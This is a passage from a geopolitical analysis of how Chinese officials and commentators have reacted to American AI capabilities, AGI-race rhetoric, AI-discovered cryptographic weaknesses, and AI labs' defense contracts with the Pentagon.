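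As Chinese models catch up with American ones, Beijing has a further worry, because Chinese labs often let anyone download their models. Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. These would be roughly the same as the limits Washington placed on foreigners in June. The discussions suggest that Beijing thinks such models are dangerous not only in American hands.

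All of this fits poorly with the version of the capability view in which Beijing fears being behind. The timing fits better if Beijing fears what American models can do and who might use them, regardless of the size of the US lead. China's lack of access to the models probably makes those fears worse, but they remained in September even though the gap had narrowed.

### The cryptography findings

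Cryptography raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets in every country. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The labs said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand quantum computers.

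The labs promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries. Beijing therefore has reason to assume that Washington, without needing a defense contract, learned of flaws in widely used cryptography weeks or months before China did and still knows more than China does.

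The first Chinese reports were nonetheless calm. On December 3 the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) covered the National Security Agency's initial warning as plain news in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026). After OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement, the Chinese technology site Zhidx (智东西) reported without objection in *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026) that the labs had gone to the US government and were still working closely with it. The technology desk of the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网科技) relayed the labs' reminder in *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明* (2026) that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. It also relayed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Phoenix did not comment on the word "adversaries", which many American readers would take to mean China.

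The most suspicious article was 胡 (2026), *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, published in Science and Technology Daily on December 7. The reporter looked for hidden meaning in the American government's statements of December 2, noticed that they referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and concluded that the labs had found something beyond the cryptography papers Anthropic had published in November. This was right, and the labs had confirmed it before the article came out.

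胡 also quoted Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected everything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption. If Prince is right about elliptic curves, China's national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, may also be affected, because it uses them. The National Security Agency warned that attackers are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A Chinese official could easily suspect the agency of doing the same to China. The article did not make that accusation, and it reported the Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell's view that nobody could exploit the weaknesses today.

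A web search found no response from China's foreign ministry by December 7, but that was only two days after the joint statement. A government that thought its own encryption might be weak would also have reason to keep quiet while it checked. Chinese officials' worries about Mythos reached the press four months after Anthropic announced it.

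## Does American talk of an AGI race alarm Beijing?

Chinese officials can judge Mythos by what it has done, but AGI is harder to judge because much of what they have heard about it is American prediction. American politicians and executives have said that the first country to build AGI could permanently dominate the others, and that the United States should be that country. If Beijing believes this prediction, it has far more reason for alarm than any defense contract could give it. If it sees the prediction as a sales pitch, the part of the capability view that rests on AGI is weak.

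### What Americans have said

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation of 2024.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The administration's National Security Strategy claims that AI "will decide the future of military power". CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* likens this claim to Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

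The labs were talking about a race years earlier. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to support every policy it wanted, from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

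Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the goal in more detail in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, keep key chips from its rivals and achieve "robust military superiority". Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or else face a stronger, AI-equipped military. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese Communist Party has long studied that collapse as a warning, so its officials are unlikely to find the phrase reassuring.

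In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected a "bipolar" world if China got the chips and a "unipolar" one, at least for a time, if it did not. In the unipolar case, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. In a footnote, Amodei added that the goal was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine. A Chinese reader would take limited comfort from that, because the United States would be the dominant power in a unipolar world.

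In January 2026, as Washington moved to allow H200 sales, Amodei called the idea "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He repeated the comparison that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Quartz described as a map of risks to civilization. Finviz quotes the essay's version, in which the seller also brags that Boeing made the missile casings. Amodei told Axios that cutting off China's chip supply would allow more time to deal with AI's dangers properly.

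Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, tied the race to military work in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) accused the Chinese Communist Party of seeking "run-the-table dominance" and urged Washington to keep China behind in chips for as long as possible. Chhabra also said it was critical for the military and the intelligence agencies to have the best capabilities of all the American frontier labs. Anyone in Beijing who read the testimony would have seen the race, the chip controls and the defense contracts as parts of a single plan.

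### How talk could lead to conflict

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed. If both assumptions hold, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the Americans finished. The paper allows three exceptions: China might not understand what was at stake, the project might stay secret, or China might think it could win.

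Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. American statements matter more in a trust dilemma because they affect what Beijing expects. Katzke and Futerman think Amodei's phrases about military superiority and 1991 give China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

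Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of it, but that it could come true if enough people act on it.

Either argument holds only if Beijing concludes that Washington wants lasting dominance, takes the speakers seriously, believes that AGI could deliver what they promise, and then responds by racing or attacking.

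Americans disagree about what winning means. The commission only advises Congress, and its idea had not significantly influenced policy when Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China can help the United States win. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. A careful Chinese analyst would therefore find several American plans, and although only some aim at permanent military superiority, all of them put the United States ahead.

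Such talk is also weak evidence of real worry, because a company that wants subsidies or contracts gains by invoking China whether or not it is worried. One American official who looked into Altman's 2017 claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". But some of the speakers have given up business for their position. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, which presumably lost it customers. And according to Transformer, Chhabra was among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. When the same person helps make the government's policy and later speaks for a lab, a Chinese official has little reason to separate the lab's lobbying from Washington's intentions.

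### Does Beijing believe in AGI?

The argument's weakest assumption is that Beijing sees AGI as a finish line. Chinese officials left AGI and superintelligence out of the AI+ Initiative, their most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through the economy. In the five-year plan of March 2026, they promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The White House had announced a race for global dominance eight months earlier, but the plan shows little sign that this alarmed Chinese officials.

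Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as similar to electricity or the automobile, an enormously useful technology that governments can manage through regulation, rather than as a "god-in-a-box". In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. It was also unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI at all.

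Chinese spending fits these accounts. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is one of the Chinese companies that openly want to build AGI, and it has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one program, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Katzke and Futerman think such a program would be too large to hide. The 600,000 H200 chips sitting in Hong Kong also suggest that Beijing is not making a serious effort to build AGI.

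Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. An official who takes their advice would not expect an American lab to reach AGI just by buying more chips.

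However, economic plans mostly show what Beijing wants from AI at home. A government can want AI to be as widely used in its factories as electricity and still fear how a rival's military will use it. Tse and Ó hÉigeartaigh also favor cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety, and their case is stronger if Beijing is not alarmed.

Xi Jinping has openly worried that China is behind in AI. Chhabra quotes him telling colleagues at a Politburo study session in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". But Xi was talking about shortages in basic theory and key technologies, which China would need to fix whether or not AGI was close.

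Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a country that does not see what is at stake. If Beijing does not expect superintelligence, it falls under that exception and has little reason to attack anyone's data centers. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Their view could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

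American talk of an AGI race has not led China to race so far. Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China in 2017, and the fear of losing a race to AGI took hold in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Nearly four years later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear to be racing.

### How Chinese officials and scholars answer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and he wanted any slowdown by democracies to be small enough to preserve their lead over China. Trump replied that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Two *Global Times* articles collected Chinese responses to the exchange.

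Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering would hamper global governance, Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. In Chen's account, Guo did not mention AGI or an American plan for military dominance. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said in the same article that Washington was worried about its shrinking lead and was letting the containment of China crowd out safety. Xin warned the United States not to use AI governance to lock in its advantage.

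The experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) were more cynical about motives. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the labs' warnings a "packaged narrative" that served investors and gave companies an excuse for not having pulled further ahead. But Li also thought that executives and politicians both treated AI as the key to American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said American officials wanted to preserve that hegemony and the labs wanted to stop competitors from catching up. Ma did not expect any lab to slow down. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans assume other countries would push them down because Americans would do the same to others.

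So these experts take American talk both as proof of intent and as lobbying. Li and Ma think the companies are protecting their money and that Washington really wants to hold China back. None of the experts quoted in the two articles mentions AGI or suggests that the United States is close to a decisive weapon. In terms of the threat model, they have a high estimate of American hostility, but nothing they say implies a higher estimate of American capability. Qi's article cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by just 2.7 percent.

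Chinese analysts also heard the same message in Amodei's call to slow down as in Johnson's refusal to, partly because Amodei's essay tied the slowdown to keeping China behind. But if they draw the same conclusion from opposite proposals, they are not learning much about American intentions from either. They had probably settled the question earlier, based on the chip controls, which cost the United States much more than proposals do.

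*Global Times* chooses experts who suit its line, and those it chose here work mostly on trade, telecoms and American politics. Military planners may think differently. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the more official *Beijing Review* after the September summit, took a gentler tone and asked whether the two powers could compete without letting their rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation".

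The clearest sign that race talk affects debate inside China is a private remark. Samm Sacks, an American China specialist, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the first line and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, but the speaker had no obvious reason to invent it. It also suggests that American statements weaken Chinese advocates of restraint without frightening anyone into an attack, which is a slower kind of harm than the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

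### Signs of change in 2026

Tse's comparison with electricity describes a policy that was already under strain. In the same interview, Tse said that AI had moved up Beijing's list of priorities because of recent jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots", and the worrying pace at which AI was automating its own development. All three concern what AI can do or has done, and Tse did not mention American speeches or defense contracts.

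In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for slowing down. But an official who accepts the warning can no longer dismiss superintelligence as an American fantasy. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that the White House has begun to call the subject of its AI talks with Beijing "superintelligence".

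Chinese companies are also talking about AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A *China Daily* interview, reprinted in Macau Post Daily as *Superintelligence development*, draws a similar distinction, describing AGI as a broadly useful tool and superintelligence as something like a living being that people might not be able to control.

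The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because Katzke and Futerman based their argument on superintelligence. They think a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as China already plans to do, in which case being first might matter less. If Chinese leaders believed in AGI but not superintelligence, they could keep treating AGI much like electricity, as a technology to adopt widely.

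A growing belief in Beijing that superintelligence is coming would be more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing rates today's American AI at 100 and an American superintelligence at 1,000. If it sees a 2 percent chance that the superintelligence will arrive soon, the expected capability is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 118. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected capability is 280. The threat becomes about 2.4 times as large even if Americans say and sign nothing new, and any later defense contract adds about 2.4 times as much to it as it would have before. Chinese officials who had dismissed the "eternal 1991" in Amodei's essay as science fiction would also have a reason to reread it.

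## How has Beijing reacted when AI labs work for the Pentagon?

Chinese ministries appear to have said very little about American labs' military work until March 2026, when two of them criticized it within ten days. Their statements are the best official evidence for the integration view. But the labs had been signing defense contracts for more than a year by then, so the ministries were probably reacting to more than the signing of contracts.

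### The deals

American AI companies moved into military work in large numbers at the end of 2024, a rush that Fortune's *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (2024) described at the time. These were the main deals of the next year and a half:

| Date | Deal | Purpose | Reported sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November and December 2024 | Anthropic teams up with Palantir, and OpenAI with the weapons maker Anduril | Give defense and intelligence agencies access to Claude; improve defenses against drones | None |
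| June 2025 | OpenAI wins a Pentagon contract | Prototypes for both combat and office work | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI win similar awards | Advanced AI for military tasks | Up to $200 million each |
| September 2025 | Google signs with the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces | Cloud computing | $48 million |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon clears xAI's Grok for classified work, and OpenAI agrees to supply classified networks | General military use | None |
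| April 2026 | Google reportedly signs a classified agreement | "Any lawful government purpose" | None |
| May 2026 | Eight companies agree to put AI on classified networks | Combining data and helping commanders decide | None |

*AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) gives the sums for the July awards, and The American Conservative reports the logistics contract. The Pentagon announced seven of the eight companies on May 1 (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*) and added Oracle later.

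A Chinese analyst could find a costlier signal in the Pentagon's budget than in these sums. Zhang Aoran notes in an article for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that the Trump administration asked Congress to raise funding for a Pentagon group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. The requested amount is 275 times the size of one of the 2025 lab awards.

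### Silence about the signings

OpenAI's June 2025 contract is a good test because the Pentagon said openly that the prototypes were for "warfighting" as well as administration. The state-run *China Daily* ran Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) as ordinary news. At a regular press conference held by China's defense ministry ten days after the announcement, the AI question that made the news was about the Chinese company DeepSeek (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). An American official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, and the ministry's spokesman called this a "slander and smear".

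Nothing in the report suggests that the spokesman mentioned OpenAI in his answer, though he could have. Web searches found no comment on the contract from the foreign or defense ministry, and no useful commentary in *PLA Daily* on any of the labs' deals. It is less certain that the ministries ignored the later signings, because their spokespeople answer many questions every week and a search could easily miss a short reply.

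Chinese technology journalists did pay attention. In *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot to Defense*, an article for the business site TMTPost, Zhang (2025) wrote that AI had gone from a purely commercial field to a core part of national security. That is close to the integration view, though Zhang treated the change mainly as a matter of the tech industry's dependence on government.

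State media had sounded more alarmed before there was any large contract to report. When OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published rules in January 2024, Global Times told readers to be on guard, asked whether the company had opened a Pandora's box, and called the change the tip of the iceberg in the Pentagon's dealings with generative AI. OpenAI was already working with the Pentagon on some cybersecurity software, but its $200 million contract was still 17 months away.

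### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A much larger fight over limits broke out in February 2026. Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). Anthropic allowed most military uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without a human in control.

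Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*).

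The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But he also wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, with six months for the Pentagon to switch to other models. Anthropic went to court.

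OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on February 28. On March 2 it added language that rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons" and bars the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using its services without a new agreement (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026).

From a Chinese official's point of view, most of this argument was about other people's safety. A ban on spying on Americans doesn't protect anyone in China. The limit on autonomous weapons could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. So could OpenAI's exclusion of the National Security Agency, which has strong reasons to break into Chinese networks. But OpenAI wrote that exclusion to reassure Americans, and it would end if the agency signed its own agreement.

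### March 2: the power grids

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, the *Financial Times* reported that the Pentagon was discussing a different project with leading AI companies, to build tools that would automatically scan China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for software flaws. OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* says the plan also covered other adversaries. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks* reports that American planners would then work the results into their war plans.

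The following Monday, a reporter from Shenzhen TV, a Chinese state broadcaster, asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about the plan. The reporter cited an American source who justified the tools as a response to "what's coming out of China". The full answer is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

Spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. She said it had attacked China's critical infrastructure, and planted tools there for later use, "even before the development of AI". She said Washington even asks big technology firms to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", which has a "grave global impact". She added that China had expressed its deep concern to the United States "through multiple channels" and would take all necessary measures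 to protect its networks.

Mao's statement is the most direct official support for the integration view. She objected to the use of private companies for military ends as wrong in itself, separate from the hacking. She also claimed that Beijing had complained in private. A private complaint is better evidence of worry than a press conference, because it doesn't win a government sympathy abroad or approval at home.

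It is unclear, however, what the private complaint was about. The *Financial Times* published its report on a Friday and Mao answered on Monday, so Chinese diplomats had only a weekend to respond to it through several channels. Either they moved unusually fast, they already knew of the plan, or Mao meant Beijing's older complaints about American hacking. No American official appears to have confirmed receiving any of these complaints.

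Mao did not name a company or mention a contract. The companies were reportedly still in talks, so there may not have been a contract to sign yet. OpenAI had announced an agreement two days earlier, but Mao did not mention it, and nobody had asked her about it.

### March 11: the "Terminator" warning

The defense ministry commented nine days later on its WeChat account. It was answering an unnamed reporter's question about the demand that companies allow unrestricted military use of AI, and about the American military's heavy use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

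Senior Colonel Jiang Bin's reply, given in full in the ministry's bilingual text, listed four dangers: the unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, its excessive influence on decisions in war, and algorithms with power over life and death. Jiang said such choices would erode ethical restraint and could lead to a loss of control, and eventually to the catastrophe in the film *The Terminator*. China also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance".

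In the English version, Jiang added that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while the Chinese text has only the vaguer principle that people should remain in charge of military AI. The version for foreigners commits China to more, which suggests that the ministry was thinking about its image abroad as well as about American weapons.

Foreign newspapers led with the *Terminator* line, but Xinhua's English report from the same day, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), left it out. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and it would probably not have dropped the most alarming sentence if the ministry had mainly wanted to spread alarm.

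Jiang also accepted the harshest description of the dispute, that the Pentagon wanted no restrictions on its use of AI. The Pentagon said it wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, and it denied wanting the two uses that Anthropic refused. Chinese officials may doubt that American law restrains the American military much, or they may have preferred the version that made Washington look worse.

### How Chinese commentators read the dispute

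The Atlantic Council's survey of Chinese articles and social media found a good deal of glee that the US government had labeled Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic had spent years warning Washington about Chinese AI, and the label had previously been used only for companies from hostile countries. One outlet called the move a sign of chaos in American technology policy.

Several commentators argued that American labs had brought this on themselves by telling Washington that their products were vital to national security. Once the government believed that, they said, it had a stronger claim to control the products. One example was Amodei's comparison of chip sales to nuclear weapons for North Korea. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher, said national security had become a "political tool" for making companies serve the government.

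Others took the dispute as proof that a lab may choose whether to work for the military but can't dictate how the military uses what it buys. They linked this to a change in Anthropic's safety policy the same month, which dropped a commitment to pause training if its models reached certain levels of danger. They saw both as cases of the state's priorities overriding a company's ethics, although Anthropic itself changed the policy.

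Zhang Aoran reached a similar conclusion about the May 2026 agreements by examining Pentagon procurement. The military has models from several companies on the same networks and can turn from one to another, so no single company can enforce its own rules. Google's reported agreement contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Zhang's article is measured and proposes remedies such as better record-keeping. It doesn't accuse Washington of preparing to attack China.

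Chinese analysts also enjoyed turning an American argument around. Washington has long warned against trusting Chinese companies' products because Chinese law obliges the companies to help Chinese intelligence. The analysts asked why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon can compel access to it. That argument is aimed at customers in other countries, and a Chinese writer could make it without feeling threatened.

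The commentary supports the integration view in one respect, because these writers cared about the terms on which labs serve the military. But very few of them seem to have been surprised, and many presented the story as confirming what they already thought about American companies.

### AI in Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in February that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The war against Iran began on February 28. Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official, later said that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018, had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

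The Venezuelan raid may be the best case for the integration view. The American military used Anthropic's model in an operation to seize a foreign head of state, even though Anthropic had stricter rules than any of its rivals. Those rules were never meant to prevent such a use, since the raid was neither surveillance of Americans nor the work of an autonomous weapon. The connection also came through a partnership signed 14 months earlier that had seemed to be about data analysis, the kind of deal whose importance is in dispute.

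Chinese writers noticed both operations. In *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, a *China Daily* article from the day of the *Terminator* warning, Yang (2026) discussed reports of Claude's role and quoted experts who feared that rushing AI into lethal weapons could set off an arms race. Zhang Aoran wrote that AI had moved from back-office work into choosing targets and coordinating missions. He argued that even if only people pull the trigger, the model shapes what they believe about the threat and which targets they consider first.

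On the first day of the war, an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. An American official told the Associated Press anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. The Chinese writer Zhang Aoran declined to blame AI, because there was no public evidence that a model or the Maven system had caused the explosion, but he used the case to explain how old data and hurried checks could lead to such a disaster.

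The Iran war also supports the capability view, because it showed what American AI could do. A demonstration on this scale would have interested the PLA no matter who supplied the software. The software also did not have to be a frontier model, since Maven combines many kinds of programs and Stanley's figures do not show how much of the work Claude did.

In June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a set of essays on AI in China and the United States. In the essay on military AI, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that each side sees the other's new deployments as pressure and responds by spending as much or more. Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both sides want to use the new technology to change the balance in their favor.

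That supports the integration view's claim that deployment matters. But Qi published his essay a month after eight American companies agreed to work on classified networks, and he doesn't name any of them. He describes the rivalry in terms of armies, weapons and command systems, and says little about the companies that supply the software.

### What provoked the reactions

These cases make it possible to compare four possible provocations: a signature, a target, the loss of a limit and use in war.

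Beijing has reacted least to the signing of contracts. The 2025 contracts drew news coverage and some business analysis in China, but searches found no official protest. On June 15, 2026, six weeks after the agreements with eight companies, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said at the United Nations that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Beijing can't easily object to contracts merely because they exist when it holds this view and its own army is buying AI.

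The reconnaissance plan explicitly targeted China. Beijing responded quickly and specifically, even though there was only a newspaper report about talks. That would be expected if Beijing cares more about what AI labs do for the Pentagon than about which labs work for it.

It is hard to tell whether Jiang was reacting more to the loss of limits or to the use of AI in war, because the reporter on March 11 asked about both and Jiang answered both. The dates help only slightly. Jiang's statement came almost a month after the reports about Claude in Venezuela and 12 days after Hegseth's deadline, but also 11 days into a war with a country friendly to China. Two of the four dangers Jiang named, violated sovereignty and machine influence over decisions in war, concern use. The other two, unrestricted use and algorithms that decide who dies, are closer to the argument about limits. The *Global Times*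 article of 2024 shows that a loosened rule could alarm Chinese journalists without any war, but not that it would alarm the defense ministry.

Ministries answer reporters' questions, and a Chinese ministry that wants to comment on something can usually count on a state broadcaster to ask about it. The two statements of March 2026 therefore probably show what the ministries wanted to talk about. Their silence about OpenAI's contract in June 2025 could have several causes, and reporters may simply not have asked.

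Defenders of the integration view can reasonably argue that signing an agreement may provoke nothing by itself but makes the later steps possible. A lab without any military agreement would not be helping to scan power grids, and the Pentagon would not be fighting it over limits. If Beijing reacts to the third or fourth step, that doesn't show the first was harmless. After Venezuela, a careful Chinese planner should also find an announcement that a lab will help the Pentagon "synthesize data" more threatening than it seemed in 2024.

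This argument applies to the labs as a group more than to any one of them, since the Pentagon had eight suppliers by May 2026.

### Has Beijing ever punished a lab for defense work?

No published account describes China sanctioning a frontier lab for working with the Pentagon. But China has punished many other American companies with military customers, so its choice of targets is some evidence of what it sees as a threat.

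On December 26, 2025, China's foreign ministry froze the Chinese assets of 20 companies and 10 executives and banned dealings with them. The ministry's *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) lists them all, including Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril; three companies that Anduril had bought; and Rhombus Power, which sells AI-based analysis to the American military. The ministry said it was responding to a large arms sale to Taiwan.

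Anduril was OpenAI's partner, so this is about as close as Beijing has come to reacting to a lab's defense work. But the ministry did not mention that partnership, and the list includes neither OpenAI nor Palantir, which gave the military access to Claude.

The sanctions Beijing imposed in June 2026, after the Pentagon added more Chinese companies to its 1260H list, are a better test. The finance ministry barred 46 American companies from government purchases, including Shield AI and other makers of military AI. MLex's *China blacklists 46 US companies from government procurement* (2026) also names Anduril and the drone maker Edge Autonomy. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports to American defense* (2026) noted that the ministry gave no reason.

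Published reports of China's blacklist mention only defense and aerospace companies. Amazon and Google had agreed seven weeks earlier to work on classified military networks, and the Pentagon had announced it in a press release, so Beijing had a strong excuse to punish them for military work if it wanted to. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times said China "blacklisted the equivalent American firms" because Washington had labelled Chinese technology companies as military firms. But the reports don't mention Amazon or Google, the American equivalents of Alibaba and Baidu.

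Beijing may have left OpenAI and Anthropic alone because it lacked the means to punish them, since neither offers its models in China. But it also spared Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the eight and do business there. Regulators had already investigated Nvidia during the dispute over chips. Beijing more likely spared these three because acting against them would have hurt its own interests. Chinese companies need Nvidia's chips, and measures against any of the three would have endangered the truce.

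Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) supports this reading. Geopolitechs had put the odds of any retaliation at about 30 percent, because Beijing only protested when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025. Three of the ten companies that lost access to Chinese exports were already on the foreign ministry's list in December. Geopolitechs still considers the purchasing ban a warning that other American companies could be next.

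Beijing often does nothing even when Washington names a Chinese company directly, so its inaction over a contract between two American parties is weak evidence that it doesn't care. That inaction is somewhat better evidence that Beijing cares less about such contracts than about Taiwan or the treatment of Chinese companies, over which it has imposed sanctions.

Chinese military purchases can't settle how Beijing has reacted to AI labs' work for the Pentagon. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Nearly all of them came before the American labs' main defense deals, so the deals could not have caused them.

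### What Beijing already assumed

Supporters of the capability view can reply that Beijing already saw the labs as part of the American state. There is much more evidence for this than what PLA writers said after AlphaGo.

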